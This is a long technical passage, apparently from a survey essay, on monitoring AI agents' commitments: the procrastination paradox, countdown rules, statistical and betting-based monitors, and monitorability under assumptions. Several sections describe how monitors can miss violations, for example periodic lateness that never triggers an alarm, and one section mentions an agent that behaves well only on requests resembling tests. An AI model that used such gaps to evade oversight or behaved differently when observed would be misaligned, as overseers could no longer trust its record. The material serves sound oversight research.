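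The paradox can arise even in consistent theories. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had constructed an endless sequence of theories in which each theory proves that whatever the next one proves is true. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, notes that these theories are consistent but unsound, meaning they prove some false statements. "Somebody presses the button at some step" is a good candidate for such a statement. A consistent theory can prove it while also proving, for each particular step, that nobody presses the button then. B has no bad prefix for a similar reason.

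Refutable goals do not have this problem. Suppose a successor proves the false statement "no agent in this chain ever pays without approval". Then some agent makes an unapproved payment, and if the agents' world is computable, even a weak theory can prove this by calculating what happens up to that payment. The successor's theory would then prove both the statement and its negation, so it would be inconsistent. A predecessor therefore needs to know only that the successor's theory is consistent to trust it about statements of this form.

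Fallenstein constructs an endless sequence of sound theories, each of which proves the next one consistent. One of the goals this construction can handle is "do not destroy the world". With these theories, a chain of agents can justify passing on a commitment like A forever. The theories do not justify the same trust in B, because if nobody ever files the report, no single event shows that the proof was wrong.

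### Certainty that somebody will press

Replacing proofs with probabilities does not remove the paradox. Fallenstein and Soares mention a probabilistic logic by Paul Christiano and colleagues that has it in almost the same form. The mathematics is simplest with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves use the device. Given a program M and a number p, the oracle O(M, p) returns 1 if M outputs 1 with probability above p, and 0 if the probability is below p. If it is exactly p, the oracle may return either answer, at random if necessary. Without this freedom, a program could make the oracle's answer wrong by querying it about the program's own output and then outputting the opposite.

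Let Aᵢ be the program that decides whether agent i presses the button, and Bᵢ the program that represents whether agent i or a later agent presses it:

Aᵢ = 1 − O(Bᵢ₊₁, 1)

Bᵢ = protect(Aᵢ ∨ Bᵢ₊₁)

By the first equation, agent i must press if the probability of a later press is below 1, and may do anything if it is exactly 1. In the second equation, "protect" asks the oracle about probabilities so that Bᵢ doesn't run Bᵢ₊₁, which would run Bᵢ₊₂, and so on without end. It uses the oracle's answers to produce a random bit with the right probability. It first asks whether the probability is above ½ and tosses a coin. On heads, it outputs the answer. On tails, it asks about ¾ after a yes or ¼ after a no, tosses again, and continues in the same way.

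Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the probabilities that Aᵢ and Bᵢ output 1. Suppose some bᵢ were below 1. By the second equation, bᵢ₊₁ is at most bᵢ, so it would also be below 1. Agent i would then have to press, which would make bᵢ equal to 1, a contradiction. So every bᵢ is 1, and at every step the oracle treats it as certain that somebody will press the button.

But once every bᵢ is 1, the first equation no longer requires anybody to press, so every aᵢ can be 0. The second equation then becomes bᵢ = bᵢ₊₁, or 1 = 1, and both equations hold. In this solution, "Somebody will press" has probability 1 even though nobody presses.

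But bᵢ = bᵢ₊₁ also holds if every bᵢ is 0, which would be the correct value when nobody presses. The equations describe "eventually" as "now, or eventually from the next step on", and both a real promise and an endlessly renewed one fit this description. "Until" (U) and its weak form (W) both satisfy a similar equation. U is its smallest solution and W its largest, and only U requires the awaited event to happen. The oracle's agents have in effect accepted a weak "eventually", which is true whatever anybody does.

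### Replies to the paradox

One reply is that step 3 of the agents' proof is an induction without a base case. Each agent's claim depends on the next agent's claim, and no claim depends on a press. The remedy is to put the agents in a well-founded order, which has no infinite descending sequence, and to let each agent defer only to a successor lower in the order. The lowest agents cannot defer, so they press. Any other agent either presses or defers to a lower one, so some agent eventually presses.

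Fallenstein and Soares discuss a chain of this type. T₀ is ZFC, and each theory Tₙ₊₁ adds to Tₙ the assumption that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that starts with T₇ can trust a successor that uses T₆, and so on down to T₀, where the agent can trust no further successor and presses. They find this unsatisfactory because the agent can justify only seven handovers. That is a serious limit for an agent meant to improve itself indefinitely, but seven may be enough for an agent with one report to file.

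Another reply is to change what the agent values. In the paradox, a press is worth 1 no matter how late it comes, but never pressing is worth 0. As the press is delayed further, the value jumps from 1 to 0 in the limit, which is possible because the set of runs with a press is not closed. If the agent instead values a press at step n at 0.9ⁿ, late presses are worth almost nothing and the jump disappears. Pressing now is worth 1 and pressing later is worth at most 0.9, so the agent presses now.

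Discounting also removes the false solution of the equations. Let vᵢ be the value of the situation at step i, and suppose nobody ever presses. Without discounting, vᵢ = vᵢ₊₁, so every vᵢ can be 1. With discounting, vᵢ = 0.9 vᵢ₊₁, so v₀ = 0.9ᵏ vₖ for every k. Since no value exceeds 1, v₀ is at most 0.9ᵏ for every k and must be 0, which means the agents can no longer assign value to a promise to press that is never kept.

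Fallenstein and Soares use the same idea with proofs. If an action is worse than the alternative, a finite calculation shows it, because after enough steps the discounted remainder is too small to make up the difference. The claim "this action is at least as good as the alternative" is therefore refutable. An endless chain of sound theories can support such a claim, so agents built this way can approve successors indefinitely.

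But discounting has to outpace any gain from waiting. If a press becomes twice as valuable at each step, a discount of 0.9 leaves it growing by a factor of 1.8, and the agent waits forever. A bounded gain can have the same effect if the agent doesn't discount. Suppose a report filed on day t is worth 1 − 2⁻ᵗ because the agent keeps improving it, and a report that never comes is worth nothing. The next day is always better, so the agent can wait forever without relying on a false proof. With a discount of 0.9 per day, the best day to file is day 3, when the discounted value is about 0.64.

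The office may also not want its agent to discount. Under B, a report in ten years counts as much as a report today, so a discounting agent has a different aim. The change is hard to accept for some aims. For example, somebody who wants a civilisation to last indefinitely may deny that any finite duration would be almost as good.

An agent whose successors can fail has a reason to act itself only for some kinds of failure. Suppose each successor tries to press but has a 10% chance of slipping, independently of the others, and the next one tries again. Ten slips in a row have a probability of one in ten billion, and the probability that nobody ever presses is zero, so the agent loses nothing by deferring. If instead there is a 1% chance at each step that somebody shuts down the whole chain, deferring by one step loses 1% of the value, and the agent presses now. This has the same effect as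 a discount factor of 0.99.

Random slips can also lead somebody to press without correcting the agents' mistaken belief that deferring loses nothing. If every agent has at least a 1% chance of pressing by accident, whatever the earlier agents did, the chance that nobody has pressed after 1,000 steps is at most about 0.004%, and somebody eventually presses with probability 1.

Finally, the paradox can arise in a finite chain of agents, although many people find it hard to take seriously because no real agent has infinitely many successors. The agents' proof uses only the premise that there is always a next step. Agents that wrongly believe this, because nobody has told them when the office will switch them off, behave like the infinite chain until the switch-off, and the button remains unpressed. The paradox disappears if the agents know which step is last. The last agent has nobody to defer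 to, so it presses. The agent before it can prove this and defers, as does every earlier agent, so the press comes at the last possible moment.

Another reason to take the paradox seriously is that people see at once that somebody has to press the button. If a formal account of reasoning gets such a simple case wrong, it is hard to trust in complicated ones. This is a fair argument against relying on unrestricted trust between agents, but it does not show that deployed agents procrastinate because of such trust.

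### A countdown in the log

The well-founded order can be made visible to the monitor. Suppose the office adds the following rule, with the ticks coming from a clock that the agent does not control:

(K) At every tick, unless the agent has already filed the report, it logs a natural number smaller than the one it logged at the tick before.

Any number will do at the first tick. Programmers use the same method to prove that a loop ends. They find a quantity, called a ranking function, that gets smaller on every pass and cannot keep shrinking forever.

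K is refutable. Any run that breaks K has a first tick at which the agent has not filed and does not log a smaller number, and the log through that tick is a bad prefix. The monitor needs to store only the last number logged.

K also guarantees that the agent files the report. Suppose the first number is n. Each tick without a report lowers the number by at least 1, so after k more ticks it is at most n − k. After n + 1 more ticks it would have to be below 0, which is impossible for a natural number, so an agent that keeps K must have filed by then.

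So K entails B, even though a log can refute K but not B. This is possible because K is stronger than B. For example, an agent that files on Friday without ever logging a number keeps B and breaks K. If an agent logs 5 on Monday, 3 on Tuesday and 3 again on Wednesday, the monitor flags a violation on Wednesday, and that verdict stands even if the agent files its report on Thursday.

Unlike B, K requires the agent to commit to a limit in advance, but it does not force the agent to work faster. In any run where the agent files the report, a countdown of the ticks remaining would have satisfied K. The agent can correct an overestimate by going from 1,000,000 straight to 12, but it can never correct an underestimate. A cautious agent will therefore start high, and a countdown from a million days is of little use. The office could cap the first number, but that would be the same as setting an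 ordinary deadline.

The same method works for C if each request has its own countdown. A single shared countdown that the agent may restart whenever it answers something would not be enough, because the agent could keep answering new requests while request 2 waited forever. With separate countdowns, every violation shows in the log and every request gets an answer.

### Countdowns with no bound at the start

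Sometimes an agent cannot name any limit at first. For example, it may have to ask the auditors how many accounts the report covers before it can estimate the work. It can still count down by using ordinals, which extend the natural numbers past infinity. The first ordinal after all the natural numbers is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, then ω·2 and larger ordinals. The countdown must end because every strictly descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

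An agent that begins with ω has not yet set a limit on how many ticks it can defer. At the next tick it must log something smaller, and everything smaller than ω is a natural number. It can choose 12 or 12 million, but from then on it must count down through the natural numbers. If it begins with ω + 3, it can log ω + 2, ω + 1 and ω before it has to choose a natural number.

For ordinals below ω·ω, the agent can log a pair of natural numbers (a, b), which stands for ω·a + b. One pair is smaller than another if its first number is smaller, or if the first numbers are equal and its second number is smaller. A log might look like this:

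| Tick | Logged pair | Does it keep the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | yes, any first pair will do |
| 2 | (1, 5) | yes, the first number fell |
| 3 | (1, 4) | yes, the second number fell |
| 4 | (0, 30) | yes, the first number fell |
| 5 | (0, 29) | yes, the second number fell |
| 6 | (0, 29) | no, neither number fell |

The second number may jump up when the first one falls, as it does at tick 4. But the first number can fall only finitely many times, and the second can fall only finitely many times while the first stays the same. So the countdown must end, and the agent must file. In the terms of the previous section, the first number is how many extensions the agent has left, and when the agent takes one, it can choose any finite length.

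Like K, the rule with pairs is refutable because the monitor only compares each pair with the previous one. But at the start there is no bound on how long the agent can postpone the report. An agent that begins with (1, 0) can follow with (0, N) for any N, and so postpone the report for more than N ticks without breaking the rule. This doesn't conflict with Theorem 3, which assumes finitely many kinds of event.

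Countdowns also let agents trust their successors. "My successors will keep the countdown rule" is a refutable claim, and Fallenstein's endless chain of theories can pass such claims on safely. An agent can then use arithmetic to prove from this claim that one of its successors will press the button. However, the countdown has to be separate from the theories, because Fallenstein shows that their strength, measured by ordinals, never rises along the chain and so must eventually stay the same.

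A countdown cannot make the agent file the report. When the numbers run out, a disobedient agent can repeat the last one, and the monitor can only flag the violation. An obedient agent may also run out of numbers before it can file, for instance if the auditors never reply. The office could therefore let the countdown end with either the report or a logged notice that the agent has given up and why. This weaker rule no longer entails B, but it does require each attempt to end, as Rao and Georgeff's axiom does for intentions. Unlike that axiom, the rule can be checked by a monitor, and the log shows whether the agent delivered the report or abandoned it.

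## The view that statistical evidence is enough

No log can prove whether an agent keeps F, the promise to answer each request within 10 minutes with probability at least 95%, because chance can make the agent look more or less punctual than it is. On the statistical view, it is enough that the monitor's alarms are wrong no more often than some known rate.

A monitor can test F in this way, and it can count silence as evidence against an agent that has no hard deadline. But it cannot test every promise that mentions a frequency.

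### Frequencies and averages

Suppose the office changes F into a promise about the long run:

(F∞) As the number of requests grows, the share that the agent answers within 10 minutes approaches 95%.

Unlike F, this is true or false of a run. As long as requests keep coming, however, every log leaves it open. Suppose the agent has been late on each of its first million requests. If it is late on only every twentieth request from then on, its share of timely answers after another n requests is about

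0.95n / (1,000,000 + n),

which approaches 0.95 as n grows. The same log could also continue with nothing but late answers, and the share would then stay at 0. Any beginning fits any limit, so F∞ is not even weakly monitorable.

A log can support an estimate of the limit only if something connects the agent's past with its future. The proof in *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) assumes that the system is a Markov chain, so the probabilities of each next step are fixed and depend only on the present state. For suitable chains, the average over time converges with probability 1 to a value that these probabilities determine, and a monitor can estimate that value.

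Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, in *Quantitative Safety and Liveness*, work out which numbers a log can bound. In their framework, a property gives each run a value instead of a yes or no. A hypothetical "ghost monitor" is given, after every event, the values the whole run could still have. A property is *safe* if this monitor eventually rules out every wrong claim of the form "the value is at least v". It is *live* if, for every run whose value is below the highest possible, there is some wrong claim of this form that the monitor never rules out. *Co-safe* and *co-live* are defined the same way for claims of the form "the value is at most v".

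For the office log at 09:25, this gives:

| Quantity | Values still possible | Claims that a log can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| shortest response time | 0 to 4 minutes | "at least v" |
| longest response time | 15 minutes or more | "at most v" |
| average response time | anything from 0 to infinity | none |

The agent took 4 minutes to answer request 1, so its shortest response time can't rise above 4 minutes. Request 2 has already waited 15 minutes, so the longest can't fall below 15. The log puts no bound on the average. If the agent answers request 2 now and every later request immediately, the average approaches 0. If it never answers request 2 and no other requests arrive, the average is infinite. The shortest response time is therefore safe, the longest is co-safe, and the average is both live and co-live.

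A run can even keep C and have an infinite average, for example if each answer takes a minute longer than the one before.

Henzinger and colleagues also extend Theorem 1 to numbers, proving that every quantitative property can be written as the minimum, on each run, of a safe property and a live one. Their example is a score that equals the average response time if no response takes longer than n minutes, and 0 otherwise. The safe part is n until a response exceeds the limit, and 0 from then on. The live part contains the average, which cannot be inferred from the log.

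Some scores can be known almost exactly after a finite time. Suppose the office rates a run at 1 if the agent never makes an unapproved payment, and at 1 − 2⁻ⁿ if the first such payment is event n. After ten events without a violation, the rating must lie between 1 − 2⁻¹⁰ and 1, so a monitor that reports 1 is wrong by less than 0.001. A monitor with finitely many states can approximate this rating to within any positive error. But a late violation barely lowers the rating, which may not suit an office that holds other people's money.

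### A chance at every step

A promise about the chance at each step is easier to test than one about the long run. Consider this version of B:

(B₁₀) At every tick before it files the report, the agent has at least a 10% chance of filing it, whatever has happened so far.

If the agent keeps B₁₀, its chance of staying silent for one tick is at most 0.9. Its chance of staying silent for the next tick as well, given that it was silent for the first, is again at most 0.9. The chance of k silent ticks is therefore at most 0.9ᵏ:

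| Silent ticks | Highest probability if the agent keeps B₁₀ |
|---|---|
| 10 | 35% |
| 22 | 9.8% |
| 44 | 0.97% |
| 66 | 0.10% |

A monitor that raises an alarm after 44 silent ticks will flag fewer than one in a hundred agents that keep the promise. This holds even if the ticks aren't independent, because B₁₀ bounds the chance at each tick regardless of what happened earlier.

The office raises the alarm after 44 ticks without a report, but the agent has not promised to file by then. If it files at tick 50, it may have kept B₁₀ throughout and been unlucky. The office can lower the threshold to 22 ticks if a missing report would be harmful, or raise it to 66 if a false accusation would be, without asking the agent for a new promise.

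B₁₀ also gives B a probability of 1, since 0.9ᵏ falls towards zero as k grows.

The promise has to state a number, because if the agent promises only some positive chance of filing at each tick, the office cannot count any length of silence as evidence that it broke the promise. With a chance of 1 in 10,000 per tick, an agent stays silent for 44 ticks 99.6% of the time. A positive chance at every tick also doesn't guarantee that the agent will ever file. If the chance is 1/4 at the first tick, 1/8 at the second, and keeps halving, the agent has about a 58% chance of never filing.

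### What a clean record can establish

Now suppose that the agent has handled 300 requests without a failure, that the requests were independent, and that the agent fails each one with the same unknown probability p. The chance of such a record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

If the agent's failure rate were above 1%, the probability of a clean record over 300 requests would be below 5%. The office can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 1%. The 95% means that the method gives a false bound at most one time in twenty, not that there is a 95% probability that this agent's failure rate is below 1%. For a clean record, the bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of requests.

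The bound never reaches zero. An agent that fails once in 10,000 requests has a 97% chance of getting through 300 without a failure. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the office would need about 3 million requests without a failure. For A, 300 approved payments support the claim that at most about 1% of payments lack approval, if payments are independent and the chance of a failure stays the same. They do not support the claim that the agent will never make an unapproved payment.

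The same arithmetic is more encouraging for F. An agent that is late 5% of the time has less than a 5% chance of answering 59 requests in a row on time, since 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048. So 59 timely answers in a row are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the agent is on time at least 95% of the time.

The 300 successes are good evidence only if the requests vary and the office chooses the sample in advance. If all 300 requests came from one client with the same question, they may provide little more evidence than a single request, because the agent would probably fail all of them or none. If the office instead waits until it has seen 300 successes in a row, even an agent that fails 2% of the time will eventually produce such a run, after about 21,000 requests on average.

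### Betting against the agent

A monitor that reads every event has no natural sample size. It checks the log after each request and stops whenever the evidence is strong enough. An ordinary statistical test shouldn't be used this way, because a test with a 5% false alarm rate can raise a false alarm each time someone repeats it on the growing log. If the agent's chance of being on time is exactly 95%, an office that retests after every request will eventually get a false alarm.

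*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) surveys methods that avoid this problem by treating a test as a betting game. A gambler starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and bets against F on every request. The gambler's money is multiplied by 10.5 if the answer is late and by 0.5 if it is on time. The monitor raises the alarm when the gambler has at least 20 units.

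At most 5% of agents that keep F will ever set off this alarm, for the following reason:

1. If the agent keeps F, each answer has at most a 5% chance of being late, given everything in the log so far. With exactly 5%, the money multiplies on average by 0.05 × 10.5 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525 + 0.475 = 1. With a lower chance of lateness, the average factor is below 1.
2. The gambler therefore never expects to gain. Suppose the gambler stops on first reaching 20 units. The expected amount after n requests is still at most 1, because stopping doesn't turn an unfavourable game into a favourable one.
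3. Let q be the chance that the gambler has reached 20 units by request n. The amount is never negative, so its expected value is at least 20q. Hence 20q ≤ 1, and q is at most 5%.
4. This is true for every n, so the chance of ever reaching 20 units is also at most 5%.

Step 4 allows the monitor to look any number of times, because the 5% bound already covers every moment at which the gambler might reach 20. This bound is called Ville's inequality, after the mathematician Jean Ville. If the office wants at most 1% false alarms, it can raise the threshold to 100.

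On the office log, the game goes like this, with two possible outcomes for a third request:

| Event | Factor | Gambler's money |
|---|---|---|
| start | – | 1 |
| request 1, answer after 4 minutes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| request 2, no answer by 09:20 | 10.5 | 5.25 |
| request 3, if late | 10.5 | 55.1, alarm |
| request 3, if on time | 0.5 | 2.6 |

Whether the gambler catches an agent that breaks F depends on the stakes. Suppose the agent is late on the first of every five requests and on time for the other four. It breaks F badly, but each cycle multiplies the gambler's money by 10.5 × 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.66. The gambler therefore never has more than 10.5 units, and the alarm never goes off.

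Smaller stakes solve this problem. Suppose a late answer multiplies the money by 1 + 19λ and a timely one multiplies it by 1 − λ. For any λ, this bet is fair if the agent is late exactly 5% of the time. The stakes above use λ = ½. With λ = 1/19, the money doubles on a late answer and falls by about 5% on a timely one, and the agent that is late on every fifth request sets off the alarm at request 26.

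The office does not have to guess the right stakes. It can give half a unit to each of two gamblers with different stakes and add up their money. If the agent keeps F, the combined game is still unfavourable, so the 5% limit still applies. Splitting the money causes some delay, because a gambler who starts with half a unit must first double it to reach a full unit.

### False alarms and missed alarms

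These tests concern promises about probabilities, but commitments such as B and C concern runs, and tolerating errors does not by itself make them easier to check. *On Probabilistic Monitorability*, by Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, shows that if a monitor's rate of correct verdicts on an unknown random system only has to stay within a fixed margin, the monitor can check exactly what it could check without the margin. If it wrongly accepts even one run, there is a possible system that produces only that run, and the monitor is always wrong on that system.

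The paper shows how a monitor can estimate probabilities if the system starts afresh many times. For a completely monitorable commitment, the monitor counts the verdicts from these runs. If an agent has a report due every Friday and has met the deadline in 45 of 50 weeks, the estimated probability that it meets the deadline in a given week is 90%. This assumes that the weeks are comparable.

To check new commitments, the office has to let the monitor make random choices or assume something about the agent. The computer scientist A. Prasad Sistla has studied both approaches with several colleagues. *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of Randomization in Finite State Monitors*, by Chadha, Sistla and Viswanathan, takes the first approach and distinguishes two kinds of error: false alarms, in which the monitor reports a violation although the agent has kept its commitment, and missed alarms,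 in which it fails to report a violation.

If a coin-tossing monitor must never raise a false alarm, allowing it to miss some violations doesn't let it detect any that an ordinary monitor can't. Suppose it has some chance of raising the alarm on a given run. Any such alarm comes after a finite log, and the monitor would have some chance of raising it on every continuation of that log. Since it never raises a false alarm, every continuation must break the commitment. The log is therefore a bad prefix, and an ordinary monitor could have raised the same alarm.

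Tolerating false alarms does help with B. At every tick without a report, the monitor can raise the alarm with a 1% chance, which in effect sets a secret deadline at random. If the agent never files, the alarm eventually goes off with probability 1. If the agent does file, its chance of avoiding a false alarm is about 90% after ten silent ticks and 37% after a hundred.

A secret limit also works for C*, the promise that all response times stay within some unnamed bound. The monitor picks a whole number k at random, giving every whole number some chance of being picked, and checks whether the agent always answers within k minutes. If the agent breaks C*, it will eventually fail this check, whatever k is. If the agent keeps C*, there is some chance that k is large enough for the agent never to fail.

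B and C* are each true exactly when at least one commitment in an infinite list of refutable commitments is true. Chadha and colleagues call commitments of this form "almost safety". Sistla and Srinivas had shown in 2008 that only these commitments have coin-tossing monitors that flag every violation with probability 1 and leave every run that keeps the commitment some chance of never being flagged.

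C is not of this form. Suppose it were the union of refutable commitments P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, and consider an agent that ignores its first request. Ignoring it forever would break C and therefore P₁, so after some finite time the log is a bad prefix for P₁. The agent then answers the first request, ignores a second until the log is a bad prefix for P₂, answers that, and so on. This agent answers every request and so keeps C, but it breaks every commitment in the list, which contradicts the assumption that C is their union.

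Even for B, the secret deadline has no known error rate, because the chance of a false alarm depends on how late the agent files. No other monitor can do better without further assumptions. If a monitor has a 99% chance of raising an alarm when the agent never files, most of that chance must fall within the first n ticks, for some n. An agent that files at tick n + 1 produces the same log up to tick n, so it faces almost the same chance of an alarm. Chadha and colleagues prove more generally that monitors with finite memory can handle only refutable commitments if a fixed gap must separate the alarm rates on good and bad runs.

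### Evidence that keeps accumulating

The office can know the error rate if it knows the probabilities that govern the agent. Sistla and other colleagues represent the system as a hidden Markov chain, in which the monitor receives outputs but not the states that produce them. CPS-VO's project page on this work, *Monitoring Techniques for Safety Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, defines two measures of a monitor: acceptance accuracy, which is higher when it raises fewer false alarms, and rejection accuracy, which is higher when it misses fewer violations.

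Kiefer and Sistla (2015), in *Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains*, use both measures to define when monitoring can succeed. Call a system *stochastically monitorable* for a commitment if, for every ε > 0, there is a monitor such that

- the chance of an alarm is at least 1 − ε on runs that break the commitment;
- the chance of an alarm is at most ε on runs that keep it.

Suppose the agent sometimes hangs at startup and never acts. Otherwise it acts in any given minute with probability ½, forever. The commitment is to act infinitely often. No log is a good or bad prefix for this commitment, so exact monitoring can never settle it. But a monitor that raises the alarm after ten minutes of initial silence detects every agent that hangs, and raises a false alarm for a working one with probability 1/1024. If it waits 20 minutes instead, that probability is below one in a million. The system is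 therefore stochastically monitorable.

The two kinds of agent must also keep producing different evidence. If they differed only in how likely they were to send a greeting in the first minute, the log would contain one weak clue, however long it ran. Kiefer and Sistla prove that an algorithm can tell in polynomial time whether a given finite system is stochastically monitorable. This corrects an earlier claim, in a paper Sistla co-wrote, that the problem was undecidable.

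One monitor compares how probable the log is if the system is faulty with how probable it is if the system is correct. It raises the alarm when the first probability is, say, 20 times the second. In the example, each silent minute doubles this ratio, so the alarm comes after five minutes, when the ratio is 32. The chance of a false alarm is at most 1/20 however long the monitor runs. If the system is faulty and stochastically monitorable, the alarm comes with probability 1, and the expected wait grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy.

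The likelihood ratio is the same quantity as the gambler's money. In the test of F, it is multiplied by 0.525/0.05 = 10.5 when the agent is late and by 0.475/0.95 = 0.5 when it is on time. These factors compare an agent that is late 52.5% of the time with one that is late 5% of the time, so they are well suited to detecting agents that are late very often.

Full knowledge of the probabilities is a strong requirement. Esparza, Kiefer and colleagues (2020) note in *Online Monitoring ω-Regular Properties in Unknown Markov Chains* that Sistla's results seem to make monitoring liveness impossible without knowing the system in advance. They avoid this requirement by letting the monitor observe the system's state, or at least recognise a state it has seen before. A system with finitely many states eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves, and it keeps visiting every state in that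 group. The monitor can then judge the commitment by the group in which the system seems to have settled.

*Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) turns this into a verdict with a confidence score. The monitor needs a lower bound on the probability of any possible transition. Suppose the bound is 10%, and the system has moved on from each state in the group 44 times without leaving the group. If one of those states had an unseen exit, the probability of the system missing it 44 times would be below 1%. With probability 1, the monitor's verdict eventually becomes correct and stays correct, and its confidence score then grows without limit. This would help with many common rules. Fischer cites a count by Bauer and colleagues in which exact monitors could never reach a verdict on 43 of 97 formulas from a collection of typical software requirements.

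### Goals that an agent can learn from samples

A related question is whether an agent can learn to keep a commitment from finite experience. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, consider an agent that learns by trial and error in an environment whose probabilities it doesn't know. The agent tries to maximise the probability that a temporal formula is true. Learning succeeds if, for any ε and δ, the agent can choose a number of trials after which its behaviour is within ε of the best possible, with probability at least 1 − δ. The agent must choose this number without using the unknown probabilities.

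They prove that this is possible for a formula if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide it. If there are finitely many kinds of event, these are the completely monitorable formulas, by Theorem 3. An agent can therefore learn to file within ten steps, but it has no such guarantee for B or A.

The argument uses two environments that look alike at first. In the office version, the agent can send its draft report through either of two channels. Usually nothing happens and it can try again. With probability p, an attempt through one channel files the report, and an attempt through the other locks the file forever. In the second environment, the channels' roles are swapped. Until the agent has seen one of these rare outcomes, it can only guess which channel is safe.

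The chance of seeing such an outcome in N attempts is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For any N, this is close to zero if p is small enough. With a million attempts and p equal to one in a billion, it is about 0.1%. Yet always using the right channel instead of the wrong one raises the probability that the agent eventually files the report from 0 to 1.

The goal "never lock the file" is refutable, but it has the same problem. A monitor only has to detect when the file locks, whereas a learner has to determine in advance which behaviour will keep it unlocked forever. So a commitment can be easy to monitor even if no learner can learn it with a guarantee.

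Yang and colleagues list several ways around the result, such as setting a finite horizon, accepting a confidence interval that may be uninformative, or making assumptions about the environment. In the office example, knowing that p is at least 10% would be enough, because the agent would then have a better than 99% chance of seeing a rare outcome within 44 attempts.

### An agent that changes after the sample

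All of this evidence comes from the past, and an agent can change. Its developer may update the underlying model, its requests may become harder, or it may behave well only on requests that look like tests. An agent that has handled 300 requests without a failure can therefore fail on every later one.

The zero-failure bound does not apply after such a change. It requires the failure rate to be the same for all requests, so a limit of 1% on the old rate does not limit the new one. A larger sample doesn't help, since the agent can change after 3 million requests as easily as after 300.

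The silence test works better, but only for detecting a breach. Silence for 44 ticks is evidence that the agent broke B₁₀ during those ticks, and no later change can undo that. The test gives no assurance about an agent that has been silent for only ten ticks so far, and it ends once the agent files.

Of the three tests, only the betting test can keep checking an agent that changes. It has no fixed endpoint, and its proof assumes only that an agent keeping F has at most a 5% chance of being late on each request. That chance can change as often as every request, anywhere between 0% and 5%, without raising the limit on false alarms.

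The gambler may still be slow to notice a change for the worse. Suppose the agent answers ten requests a day on time for 364 days, then answers every request late. By the end of day 364, the gambler has halved the original unit 3,640 times. The money would reach 20 units only after 1,075 late answers in a row.

Holding money back for a new gambler each day solves this problem. If the gambler of day k starts with 1/(k(k + 1)) units, the starting amounts add up to 1, so the false alarm rate for all the gamblers together stays below 5%. The gambler who joins on day 365 starts with about 1/134,000 of a unit and needs only seven late answers in a row to reach 20 units.

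## The view that the log needs knowledge of the agent

Someone who knows the agent can rule out continuations of a log that the agent would never produce, and may then reach a verdict that the log alone does not support. Suppose the office gave its agent a payment key that works only once. The approved payment at 09:06 used up the key, so no unapproved payment can follow. The verdict on A is then "kept", although no log alone can confirm A.

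Bollig classifies systems by the kind of model the monitor has of them. The monitor has an accurate model of a white box, an incomplete model of a gray box, and no reliable model of a black box. The first section's verdicts apply to an agent treated as a black box.

### Monitoring under an assumption

The assumption that time keeps advancing, which made D refutable, is knowledge of this kind. In 2020, Henzinger and Saraç, in *Monitorability Under Assumptions*, extended the idea to monitorability. Let Φ again be the set of runs that we regard as possible, and consider only logs that begin some run in Φ. Then

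- a log is good relative to Φ if every run in Φ that begins with it keeps P;
- a log is bad relative to Φ if every run in Φ that begins with it breaks P;
- P is monitorable under Φ if every log can continue, within Φ, to one that is good or bad relative to Φ.

Their first example makes the response commitment C monitorable. Suppose the office knows that its agent has a fault: if a request arrives while an earlier one is still waiting, the agent hangs and never answers anything again. In symbols,

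□(request → ○(¬request W (answer ∨ □¬answer))).

(The formula in the paper lacks the ○. Read literally, it says that no answer ever follows a request.)

At 09:25, C is still open, because the agent may answer request 2 before another request arrives. If request 3 arrives at 09:26 while request 2 is still waiting, C is broken then, even though C has no deadline. Two requests in a row can follow any log and would break C, so C is monitorable under this assumption.

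The verdict is only as reliable as the assumption. If the agent answers request 2 at 09:40, it never had the fault, and the monitor's report of "broken" was wrong. The answer would appear in the log and refute the assumption, so the mistake can be detected.

For every commitment, some assumption makes it checkable, but a useful assumption has to come from facts about the agent. Henzinger and Saraç give a method for making any commitment refutable, which excludes every run that breaks the commitment without having a bad prefix. A commitment to do something infinitely often has no bad prefixes, so the method excludes every run that breaks it, and the office would be assuming that the agent keeps its promise. For the same commitment, their method for making commitments confirmable excludes every run that keeps the promise, and their method for making them monitorable leaves no runs at all. The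 first two methods also produce liveness assumptions, so the office could never refute them from a log.

More knowledge can also make a commitment unmonitorable. The combination of A and C is monitorable because any log can be followed by an unapproved payment, which would break it. If the office then installs a payment system that makes unapproved payments impossible, only C is left in doubt, and no log can settle C. Henzinger and Saraç give an abstract example of the same kind. The office loses nothing, because the only verdict it could have reached was that an unapproved payment had broken the combination, and that can no longer happen. C⁺ likewise stops being monitorable once the office knows that the company will never release the agent from its duties.

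Knowing that an agent is one of two versions may not be enough to settle a commitment, even if knowing which version would be. Suppose one version sends the message "ready" only if it will answer every request, while the other sends it only if it will ignore some request forever. An office that knows which version it has can settle C when the message arrives, but an office that doesn't know can't settle C from the message or from anything later in the log. Henzinger and Saraç prove that this problem cannot arise if the two assumptions about the agent never lead to opposite verdicts on the same log or on a log and its extension.

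Assumptions can also make monitors simpler. Suppose payments must never outnumber approvals, and approvals must never outnumber invoices. A monitor needs two counters to check both conditions, but only one if the accounting system already guarantees the second.

### An agent with finitely many states

Knowing how much memory an agent has can be enough to prove, from an action's absence in a finite log, that the agent will never take that action. An agent is deterministic if its current state and input determine its next action and next state.

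**Theorem 4.** If a deterministic agent with at most N internal states receives no further input and stays silent for N steps, it stays silent forever.

The proof uses the agent's states before the first silent step and after each of the N steps, N + 1 in total. Only N different states exist, so some state appears twice, and the agent was silent between the two appearances. With no new input, it must do after the second appearance what it did after the first, so it keeps returning to that state without ever acting.

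No smaller number would do. An agent can count through N − 1 silent states and act in the last one.

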